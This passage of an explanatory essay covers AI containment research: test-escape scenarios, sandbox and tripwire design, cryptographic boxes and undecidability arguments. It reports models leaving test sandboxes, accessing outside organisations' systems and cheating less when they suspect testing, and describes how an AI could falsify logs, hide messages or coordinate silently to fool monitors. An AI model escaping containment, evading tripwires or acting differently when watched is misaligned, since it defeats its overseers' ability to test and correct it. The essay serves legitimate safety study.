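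3. The software that passes the score to the AGI stores it in a larger field, so a higher score may be possible. The AGI finds a flaw in this software and runs code on the server.
4. On the server it discovers humanity, the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.
5. It sets out to raise those scores too.

People have already done most of what the first two steps require. In Super Mario World, a later game in the series, a player working with software tools made the console run arbitrary code. Players find such tricks by studying how the program uses its memory, and an AI learning by trial and error would have almost no chance of finding the same one. If the trick requires the right choice among ten button combinations on each of 50 successive frames, random play will succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and the AI can't tell from the score whether it is getting closer. It therefore has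 to think of the game as a program. A very clever human might do that, though perhaps not one who had never seen anything except the game.

The motive in the third step is very strong if the AI suspects that the larger field exists. An eight-byte field can hold a score about 4.3 billion times the old maximum, so an AI that maximises its expected score would risk the old maximum for any chance better than about one in 4.3 billion of reaching the new one. But nothing in the game reveals the larger field, so the AI has to guess that it exists. Babcock and colleagues point out that each escape from a restricted environment brings an enormous reward and that training strengthens whatever led to a reward, so an AI that has escaped once may well look for another way out. Developers could weaken the motive by treating all scores above a modest ceiling as equal.

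The AI would learn little from a server with no network connection and few files. An AI that had only ever played a platform game also could not read the documentation, which was an obstacle for the game-playing systems of 2016. Language models don't face this obstacle, because they already know about people and the internet when the test begins.

The last step is the weakest, since an AI that cares only about its own score gains nothing from other people's games. The paper's warning that the system may "forcefully emancipate" those games is probably half joking. Omohundro's chess robot suggests a more plausible ending, in which the AI has its maximum score and treats anyone who might reset the machine as a threat.

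If each of the five steps had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. This is a poor estimate of the overall risk, because an AI could leave its test environment in many other ways. The example only has to show that an AI with a harmless goal and no interest in people can have a reason to break out, and the first three steps are enough to show this.

### Tests that may be unsafe to run

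Babcock and colleagues also listed what a wide range of AGIs under test would probably want. An AGI that knows it has goals would want AGIs like itself to keep existing. If it knows it is being tested, it would want to take control of the test environment and to pass the test, even if it lacks the property being tested for. If it guesses that an outside world exists, it would want to influence that world, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. It would also want to find any security flaws that could help.

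Testing an AGI safely is a circular problem. Developers learn an AGI's capabilities and goals mainly by testing it. To test it safely, they need a container strong enough to hold it, but they can't know how strong that is without already knowing its capabilities and goals. "The AGI Containment Problem" concludes that the tests that would reveal these "are not necessarily safe themselves".

Developers can partly escape the circle by working upwards from weak systems. Suppose a container holds any system with a capability of up to 100 on some scale, the last system measured 80, and each new one is at most 20 per cent more capable. The next system can then reach at most 96, so it is safe to test. The one after that could reach 115, so the developers must strengthen the container first. This fails if a system jumps from 80 to 150, or if it hides its ability when measured. The 2016 paper therefore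 requires a container to hold even an AGI significantly more intelligent than its developers expected. It also warns that the first human-level AGI may come as a surprise, from a design meant for narrower tasks. In the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues add the possibility of a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so fast that developers have no time to learn about the AGI by experiment.

Tests have since harmed people outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to the language model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so the model did not have to escape containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in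 our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts a case closer to the Mario story. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Later models have done better. Anthropic tested some of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

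The improvement may therefore partly reflect an AI trying to pass the test, as the 2016 paper expected. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the mention and 53 per cent with it.

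peralice called these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. If Mythos 5.2 held back by the same factor of about five in the sandbox, its rate when it suspected nothing would be around 15 per cent, still far below the 39 per cent of Mythos 5. Suspicion would have to reduce the rate almost thirteenfold to explain the whole difference. Opus 5.5 also did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, although awareness of being tested shaped its choices somewhat less often, in 36 per cent of audit transcripts against 43, by the figures that cheema cites. Some of the improvement is probably real.

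There is less evidence that these models want to survive or spread. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, and rated the incident low in severity. The company judged that the problem behaviour its own monitoring caught was aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. That is closer to the Mario player, which breaks out because doing so helps with its task, than to an AI that wants to copy itself across the internet.

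### Six requirements

A container in this sense is an addition to the software that an AGI runs on, or a modification of it, which stops the AGI from breaking rules its developers rely on. Ideally, everything the AGI does is a series of deterministic function calls, which always give the same output for the same input and have no other effect. Babcock and colleagues derive six requirements from this ideal:

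1. The container prevents unintended input and output. Besides the internet, this covers radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything the AGI stores in one test to read in the next.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the AGI sees the computation it really performed and not one it chose to display.
3. It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AGI down when they detect a warning sign. The AGI can neither remove these nor examine them in detail.
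4. It makes every run reproducible. All randomness comes from a starting number, or seed, that the developers control.
5. It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test. The AGI must never be able to rewrite the firmware, the software built into the hardware.
6. It keeps simultaneous tests from exchanging information.

Several of these concern trustworthy results more than escape. An AI that stays in its box but falsifies its own logs has not escaped under Yampolskiy's 2012 definition, yet in a laboratory it has defeated the container, because the developers may release it based on those logs.

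Reproducibility is the least obvious requirement. Suppose an AGI misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, depending on a random number. If the number came from a recorded seed, the developers can replay that run with more instruments attached. If it came from tiny variations in hardware timing, they may need another thousand runs to see the behaviour again. Replays also help to detect unintended channels, because if two runs with the same inputs and seed differ, the AGI has received some input that the developers did not supply. Reproducibility is hard to achieve on large parallel machines, where the order of calculations can vary between runs and change the rounding.

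The container must also guard against flaws in the AGI's own program. If one component passes unusual values to another that handles them badly, the AGI might be able to run new code inside itself "by thinking certain thoughts". Testers who checked only the barrier between the AGI and the outside would miss such a flaw.

Developers can fail to prevent unintended channels even when there is no clever adversary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. A wider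 search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

### Isolation in layers

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought that developers could build a container largely from existing tools. They discussed five kinds of tools in the two papers.

| Kind of isolation | What it restricts | Why it is not enough alone |
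| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical isolation (an "air gap") | Connections to other computers | It does not protect logs, monitors or hardware, and staff may add connections to get round technical problems |
| Rules of the programming language | The operations a program can express | Programs usually rely on components written in less safe languages, and some computations can disturb the hardware itself |
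| Operating-system sandbox | The files and system functions a program may use | Researchers keep finding flaws |
| Virtual machine | An inner operating system's control of the hardware | Researchers keep finding flaws, and graphics processors lack some of the protections of ordinary ones |
| Instruction-level emulation | Each instruction, which software carries out in place of the processor | It is very slow |

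For their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual machine they looked at. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that a human could find easily enough, but saw no reason to believe that this would stop something smarter. These tools were also designed for single computers, and developers would have to adapt them to the clusters of connected machines with graphics processors on which they expected AGIs to run.

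The papers slightly undervalue the air gap. It leaves test results unprotected, as they say, but it does not depend on anyone choosing the right settings. A real air gap would have prevented the four incidents that began with a misconfiguration.

Since any one tool may fail, the papers recommend defence in depth, with layers arranged so that the AI must break the inner ones before it can attack the outer ones. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each layer. If these chances are independent, three layers reduce the overall risk to one in 1,000. They won't be fully independent, because an AI that is good at finding flaws in one program is probably good at finding them in others. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the AI can break anything its developers build, the overall risk is 2.1 per cent with three layers and 2 per cent with ten. The guidelines advise combining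 tools of different kinds, since tools of the same kind tend to share weaknesses. This reduces the risk from shared weaknesses but does little about the risk that the AI can break anything its developers build.

Layers also give developers time to notice an attack. If each attempt to break out has a 1 per cent chance of success, an AI that can keep trying unnoticed will eventually succeed. But if a monitor detects half the failed attempts and shuts the AI down for good, the chance that it ever succeeds falls to about 2 per cent. The monitors should sit in the outer layers, where they are harder for the AI to detect and disable. This calculation assumes that attempts look suspicious, but a capable AI may be able to prepare most of an attack without doing anything unusual.

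Some routes bypass the layers. The AI's output, for example, goes to people and other programs, and an image could contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the program that displays it. Babcock and colleagues considered these routes more critical to defend because they reduce the effective depth of the whole system.

### Tripwires

Bostrom had suggested tripwires in *Superintelligence*, but an AI with full control of its hardware could remove them. Babcock and colleagues saw this as a reason for internal barriers, which would keep the AI from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are.

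Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy distinguished two kinds of tripwire. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to how the program is running, such as signs that it has modified itself or that code is running where it shouldn't. Developers can design technical tripwires without knowing how an AGI will work, but semantic ones require detailed knowledge of its algorithms. They therefore advised researchers to leave the contents of semantic tripwires for later and to work on where to put them and how to hide them.

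A form of semantic monitoring now exists. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, as cheema describes them, an investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 the extent to which a state, such as awareness of being tested, is present and connected to the model's behaviour. These audits happen after the run, whereas a tripwire would have to make the same judgement during the run, and reliably enough to justify stopping it.

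The guidelines warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that gives too many false alarms, "to disastrous effect". Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 runs a month, and one real attempt to break out occurs in that time. If the tripwire gives a false alarm in one run out of 1,000 and catches nine out of ten real attempts, only about one alarm in twelve is real. Making the tripwire less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but developers would miss more real attempts.

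The guidelines also suggest that an alarm may have to censor the details of what happened, presumably because an AI could trigger it on purpose to get a message to someone. This censorship conflicts with the purpose of a laboratory, since the censored details are the ones researchers most need to understand the system.

Repeated testing creates another problem, which a secure reset does not solve. A reset erases whatever the AI has learned about the tripwires, but the developers remember which version set them off. If they keep adjusting the AI until the alarms stop, they may end up with one that has no wish to deceive them, or with one whose deception the tripwires can't detect. Reserving some tripwires for a final check would help, as long as the developers did not adjust the AI again after it failed that check.

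### What the AI may know

Security engineers usually know which information they have to protect, but this is much less clear with a contained AGI, because almost any information could help it plan an attack. Babcock and colleagues give as their first examples personal details of the researchers, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the AGI's own software and hardware. A somewhat cleverer system could learn psychology from novels and work out what sort of machine it runs on from a physics textbook, and it might not need books at all if it can do experiments.

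Hiding such things resembles "security through obscurity", or relying on an attacker's ignorance, which security engineers generally despise. The guidelines defend it here on the grounds that researchers control everything a contained AGI learns from, while users of an ordinary program can study it for as long as they like. Researchers disagree about how much the AGI could infer from a little information. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligence could learn much of how the world works from very little data, whereas Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that knowledge requires extensive, gradual observation.

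The guidelines describe three levels of strictness. At the lowest, researchers avoid giving the AGI sensitive material, perhaps with a filter to catch what they miss in a large dataset. At the next, the AGI interacts only with a virtual world or a narrow domain that contains few clues about the outside world, as with DeepMind's system for playing Atari games. At the highest, its entire computation happens inside a virtual world, with a proof that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. According to the guidelines, such a proof may not be achievable.

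Value learning is meant to make containment unnecessary, but it also makes an AGI harder to contain during testing. An AGI needs information about people to learn what they value, and the same information helps it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some of this information might be enough for learning values without being enough for manipulation, but they still expected value learning to make hiding information less effective.

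Limits on conversation cause a similar problem. The 2016 paper suggests that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level people should handle even its logs with great care. Developers would therefore be able to learn less about a system as it became more capable, which is when they most need to understand it.

A single scale of intelligence is also too simple for this decision. The guidelines borrow a list of abilities from Bostrom, including strategy, hacking, technology research and social manipulation. An AGI that is strong in hacking but weak in persuasion mainly threatens the software around it, and talking to it may be fairly safe. If it is instead persuasive but weak in hacking, it could convince someone to release it even when the software is excellent.

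Few people would be involved, so the laboratory could screen and train them carefully. But they would be under great stress, and one of them might release the AGI for ideological reasons. A working AGI would also attract spies. Training the researchers would not protect against messages that reach cleaners, technicians or strangers, who may not realise that plugging in a cable could matter.

### Light, medium and heavy

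Both papers sort containment into three grades, but their definitions differ.

| Grade | *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) | *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Small costs, like those of developing and using a software library | Simple and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to reach human-level AGI |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Modest extra costs, within the same order of magnitude |
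| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | Strong theoretical reason to believe that the AI cannot circumvent it |

The 2016 scale ranks containment measures only by how much they burden developers. Keeping an off switch within reach is light containment, and restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers, as Yampolskiy's safe questions do, is heavy. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy note that heavy measures may allow theoretical guarantees, which could make them a "gold standard". In 2017 they defined heavy containment by its potential for such guarantees, but still defined light and medium containment by the burden on developers.

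The two definitions can classify the same container differently. If someone proved a virtual machine secure and gave it away as an easy download, it would be light containment under the 2016 definition and heavy under the 2017 one. The guidelines' examples of heavy containment are a small number of yes/no answers, encrypted computation, and a data centre in a very inaccessible place. The remote data centre fits the 2016 definition better, because it is expensive but no theory shows that an AI there could not persuade the staff to let it out.

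The guidelines would have been clearer if they had separated cost from confidence, because developers need to know both. Their medium measures include specialised hardware, outside supervision that the laboratory tests with drills, and preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. The cost of each can be roughly estimated, but how much safety they add is unknown, and calling them "medium" may suggest that they provide about half as much as heavy containment.

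The grades matter because developers would choose different ones at different times. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues thought that research at the time needed no more than light containment, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything stricter. They doubted that light containment would be enough for an AGI that could demonstrably improve itself. In the guidelines, they describe it as particularly relevant to groups that do not yet have an AGI and need only make sure that one doesn't escape before they notice they have built it. Researchers who know that they are close to human level would probably accept medium containment. Babcock and colleagues expect these researchers to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind their competitors.

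If that is right, the strongest containment that a competitive laboratory would use is not guaranteed to hold a superintelligence. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy accept this, since they aim to make early testing safer and leave the rest to value learning and corrigibility. Their case for containment therefore depends on how likely developers are to achieve both while their systems are still weak enough for a medium container to hold.

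In the 2016 paper, Babcock and his co-authors proposed projects for others rather than building a container themselves. These included adapting existing sandboxes to machine-learning software, checking that software for flaws, and writing debuggers that a hostile program can't deceive. They also suggested putting a security researcher in the position of a contained AGI to see what the researcher could do. This would be a technical counterpart to Yudkowsky's games, with the advantage that the organisers could publish and repair any flaws they found. An escape would prove that the container was inadequate, but a failed attempt would prove much less. The guidelines quote Schneier's Law, which explains why: "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break."

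## What can be proved about containment

A proof that a container is secure would be better evidence than a failed attempt to break it, because a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed a box whose security would follow from the mathematics of encryption, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy later cited it as an example of heavy containment. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a theorem about what computers can compute to argue that containment is impossible.

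### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them first. In a toy version, a woman wants a stranger to add 5 and 8 for her without learning either number. She adds a secret random number to each, say 17 and 40, and gives him 22 and 48. He returns their sum, 70. She subtracts 57, the total of her secret numbers, and gets 13.

The toy version can only add, but a fully homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply, which is enough to carry out any computation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. It lets one person run another's encrypted program and get an encrypted result that only the holder of the secret key can read.

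Homomorphic encryption is usually meant to protect data from whoever owns the computer, but Christiano wanted to use it to protect the owner from the program. In a later comment under *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he recalled being amused by the idea of "encryption protecting us from the data".

### Christiano's encrypted box

Christiano imagined researchers who can build a powerful AI but not a friendly one. They do, however, have an automatic test that recognises a friendly AI. His scheme works as follows:

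1. The operators encrypt the AI, along with whatever data about the world it needs, and run it on a computer far from the secret key.
2. The AI has a fixed time in which to write the code of a new, friendly AI. This code is encrypted too.
3. The operators destroy the first AI and run the friendliness test on the new code, without decrypting it.
4. They decrypt a single bit, which is the result of the test.
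5. If the code failed, they decrypt nothing else. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The scheme lets the operators give the AI a whole library, whereas Chalmers had advised keeping it ignorant. It prevents the AI from observing the key, the hardware or the people outside, and prevents everyone outside from observing the AI. An encrypted program can't finish early, because that would reveal something about the hidden data, so its running time carries no message. Heat and radio signals carry no message either. If the AI could affect them in a way that a feasible computation could detect, the effect would distinguish its encrypted run from that of a harmless program, and the encryption would have failed.

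This guarantee is much stronger than an air gap's because it doesn't depend on identifying every covert channel. The box still leaks information, as Chalmers argued any useful box must, but only one bit and the output of an AI that has passed the test.

The guarantee depends on encryption that relies on mathematical problems nobody has proved to be hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open question about the limits of efficient computation. People therefore trust the encryption because experts have failed to break it, which is weaker evidence if the contained AI is better at mathematics than those experts. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses attacks that an unreleased Claude model found on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack breaks homomorphic encryption,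 but both show that AI can find weaknesses that human experts had missed.

The key is another weak point, because any computer that uses it gives off some radiation, from which a powerful AI might recover the key. For readers who were "fantastically paranoid", Christiano suggested doing the computations that use the key on a quantum computer.

### The friendliness test

Christiano thought the weak point of his scheme was the test, not the quarantine. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers as an AI modified itself. Vetting a finished AI built by an enemy would require much stronger proofs.

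Christiano answered that the boxed AI could write the proof. The test would then only have to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. But someone would first have to define friendliness in a formal language, and Christiano conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem.

The test may reject friendly AIs, since the operators can try again, but it must never accept a hostile one. A test that wrongly accepted one hostile program in a trillion would be good enough for programs that people wrote in good faith, but the boxed AI would be looking for those exceptions.

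### When a correct answer does harm

The box could also be used on any other problem whose answer a program can check, such as proving a theorem. Two days after his first post, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano explained why checking the answer isn't enough. Most problems have many correct answers, and a hostile AI can pick the one that does the most damage. A valid proof could contain a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

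Christiano's remedy was never to read an answer that the AI had chosen. A filter checks the answer and reports only whether it is valid, always after exactly ten minutes. The operators then reconstruct an answer bit by bit. They ask one AI for a solution that begins with 0, and if it fails, they ask a new AI for one that begins with 1. They find each later bit the same way, rewarding each AI that succeeds and punishing each one that fails. This takes about two questions per bit, but he thought that cleverer methods could extract a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions.

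These one-bit replies are safer than the answers to Yampolskiy's safe questions, because an AI can't falsely claim success. It can only lie by staying silent, but that may be enough to steer the operators to a dangerous solution. Suppose the valid solutions are 0010, 0111, 1010 and 1101, and the last one is dangerous. Honest AIs lead the operators to 0010, the first in order. But if one AI hides the solutions that begin with 0 and another hides the one that begins with 10, the operators arrive at 1101.

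Both of these AIs would accept punishment to benefit a later AI. Christiano's design depended on each AI caring more about its own reward. Commenters objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, by predicting one another's choices, much as several oracles might agree on the same lie. Christiano first defended the design, then added a note that it "doesn't work at all".

Even with honest AIs, the method would only ensure that no AI had influenced the choice. If nearly all the solutions are harmful, the operators will probably get a harmful one. Christiano gave the example of a world where almost every cure for cancer also wipes out humanity.

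### The price of encryption

*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that fully homomorphic encryption makes a computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times slower. Christiano's first post gave the AI a couple of hours to work, and at those rates two hours of ordinary computing would take between 83 days and 228 years. *FHE Can't Save Us* also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds, which would imply a slowdown in the billions.

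Special hardware would help, but even the post's very optimistic scenario leaves a slowdown of 10 to 100 times. A company that spends $100 million on training a model would have to spend at least $1 billion to train it inside the box. The post also warns that whoever held the keys would decide whether the world got a superintelligence, which is a dangerous amount of power for any one group.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s. It divides the program among three computers so that none of them holds any information about it. To share the number 5, the operator picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as 5 + 3*x*, and gives each computer one of its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. To share the number 2, the operator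 might use 2 + 4*x*, with the values 6, 10 and 14. Each computer adds its own two numbers, and the results, 14, 21 and 28, lie on a line that crosses the axis at 7, the sum of 5 and 2, although no computer held either number. In the real scheme, the slopes are random and the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, so a single value reveals nothing.

This method needs no unproved assumption about how hard certain problems are to solve, and a test on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, ran only about three times slower than normal. A large AI would probably slow down more. The computers must exchange messages to multiply, and the post recommends keeping them at least a kilometre apart because some covert channels have a range of nearly 90 metres. A signal takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, in which time an ordinary processor completes about 10,000 cycles. The computers can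 do many multiplications at once, but they must wait whenever one depends on the result of another.

The proof also assumes that no two computers leak their shares to each other, because two points determine a line. Engineers still have to determine whether real machines leak, as they did in Lampson's day.

Christiano, like Babcock and colleagues, came to think such methods too demanding to be practical. In his later comment he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown might be too much, and that AI companies would deploy systems widely enough to cause a lot of trouble well before a tightly boxed AI could transform anything. He expected less demanding protection against covert channels to be more useful. He had never recommended the approach, and his second post of 2010 included the disclaimer "I do not think AI boxing is a good idea".

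### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a general method that can always determine, in a finite time, whether a given program will stop on a given input. Running the program isn't enough, because one that has not stopped after a year may still stop later.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program called Halt could always do this correctly. A second program, Contrary, takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop. Halt is wrong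 either way, so it can't exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and his colleagues applied this result to a program that checks whether other programs are harmful. They call it Harm(*R*, *D*), where *R* is the program under examination and *D* is its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time.
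2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then does something that harms people.
3. Running *T* harms nobody. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly if *T* halts, because otherwise it never reaches the second part.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker finds it harmful, *T* halts, and if not, *T* runs for ever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved this impossible, so the checker can't exist.

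The contradiction comes from the checker's answer, so nobody has to run HaltHarm. The proof is correct. Henry Gordon Rice used the same idea in 1953 to prove that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes a harmful operation. A perfect strategy would need a perfect harm-checker, which they argue cannot exist, so they conclude that containment in this sense is impossible.

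The paper's definition of containment is quite different from Yampolskiy's or Babcock's. Under this definition, a sealed computer with no outputs does not count as a control strategy, because it also stops harmless actions. The proof even relies on ordinary containment. In step 3, *T* can't harm anyone because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world".

The wording of the question also changed. In the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the question was whether people could guarantee containment if they could write down perfectly reliable control strategies. In the published article, it is whether experts could reliably verify that an AI is harmless if it could be contained perfectly while they tested it. This second question is about when to release an AI, so the title no longer fits it well.

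### Particular programs

Many press accounts took the article to mean that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applied the halting problem to machine ethics, also notes that an algorithm may answer correctly for some inputs.

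Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs but can still solve the problems people care about. This seems right, though an AI that writes and runs its own software, as language models now do, comes closer to the article's assumption than CSER's example does. Even then, an AI that can run any program will not necessarily run one whose behaviour nobody can predict. CSER also accepted that a system may be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice.

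Alfonseca and colleagues gave a second illustration, the busy beaver, which is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify it, and when they wrote, nobody had settled the case of machines with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps and then stops. It sorted through all the machines and found proofs for the difficult ones, which is how people usually deal with undecidable problems.

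Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers either, because it requires unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2*ⁿ* possible states, so if it runs for more than 2*ⁿ* steps without outside input, it must be repeating itself and will never stop. Waiting that long is impractical, since even 300 bits could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

### A checker that errs on the safe side

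Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that, in the best case, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But the checker's designers can choose which errors it makes. For example, if only one instruction in a programming language does harm and programs can't create new instructions, a checker that rejects every program containing that instruction will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject harmless programs that contain the instruction and never run it.

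| Program | Does it do harm? | Cautious checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prints "I am not dangerous" and stops | No | Accepts |
| Adds 2 and 2, then does harm | Yes | Rejects |
| Loops for ever, with a harmful instruction after the loop | No | Rejects |
| Runs *T*, then does harm | Only if *T* halts | Rejects |

This checker never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones, such as the third. The theorem does not limit how many harmless programs a checker may reject. Christiano's friendliness test likewise could reject friendly AIs but must never accept an unfriendly one. It also avoided the theorem by requiring the AI to supply a formal proof, because a computer can always check such a proof, even when no general method could find one.

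It is difficult to be cautious without rejecting everything useful. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that formal verification, which proves properties of particular programs, could work for a superintelligence. They thought it works only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input. This objection is stronger than the theorem. In the proof, harm is a labelled instruction, but a real AI might do harm by persuading someone to do something foolish. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers such cases, which would be hard to check even if every program halted.

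*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI after it is built, and argues that safety should come from its architecture. It proposes that designers guarantee that the system always halts after a finite number of steps. This avoids Turing's theorem, but safety is still hard to prove in practice. A language model, for example, already uses a fixed number of operations to produce each word, yet its developers can't prove that its answers are harmless.

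Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputed the article's use of Rice's theorem. He found that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, moral or contained, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible. The article's proof about harm-checkers doesn't need Rice's theorem, but its further claim that people may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived depends on it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses the theorem, to argue that the alignment of AGI can't be verified, and Yampolskiy has drawn on similar limits in arguing that people can't control advanced AI. Rice's theorem, like Turing's, leaves room for proofs about particular systems and for checkers that err on the side of caution.

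### Limiting the outputs

Alfonseca and colleagues were fairly cautious about what their result means in practice. They noted that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, confident "for all practical purposes" that nothing terrible will happen. They thought it unclear whether the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and acknowledged that computability theory can't answer that question.

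A box does not have to predict what the AI will do. HaltHarm is dangerous only because its language includes a harmful operation, and a box is meant to remove such operations. A channel limited to yes or no can carry nothing else, whatever program is on the other end and whether or not that program halts. Christiano's encryption also works the same way for every program inside it, so his result is compatible with the theorem.

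The AI's permitted answers may still do harm, but if there are only a few, the operators can examine the answers instead of the program. Even a very short list needs careful study, because a single bit may be enough to select a very damaging outcome (Schroeder de Witt, 2026, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*).

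## How other safety researchers judged containment

Between 2014 and 2018, safety researchers judged containment in surveys, in a widely read book and in lists of problems they wanted others to work on. Their coverage of it ranged from three pages to none. Most of those who discussed it thought a box could help with early systems but would not hold a superintelligence. Some also objected that even if a box worked perfectly, other people might not use one.

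### A first line of defence

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed dozens of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Yampolskiy had written one of the proposals under review, so the review was not fully independent.

In his 2012 survey, Yampolskiy reported a consensus that confinement is impossible to maintain. He and Sotala later reported a milder consensus, that external constraints on an AGI might buy time with less advanced systems but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones".

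They thought it might be worth developing confinement software that anyone could install easily and cheaply, in case a team developed AGI unexpectedly. Such a team might have spent little on security, and would be more likely to use a box that somebody else had already built. Its AGI might also be limited enough for a simple box to hold. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy later made much the same case for light containment.

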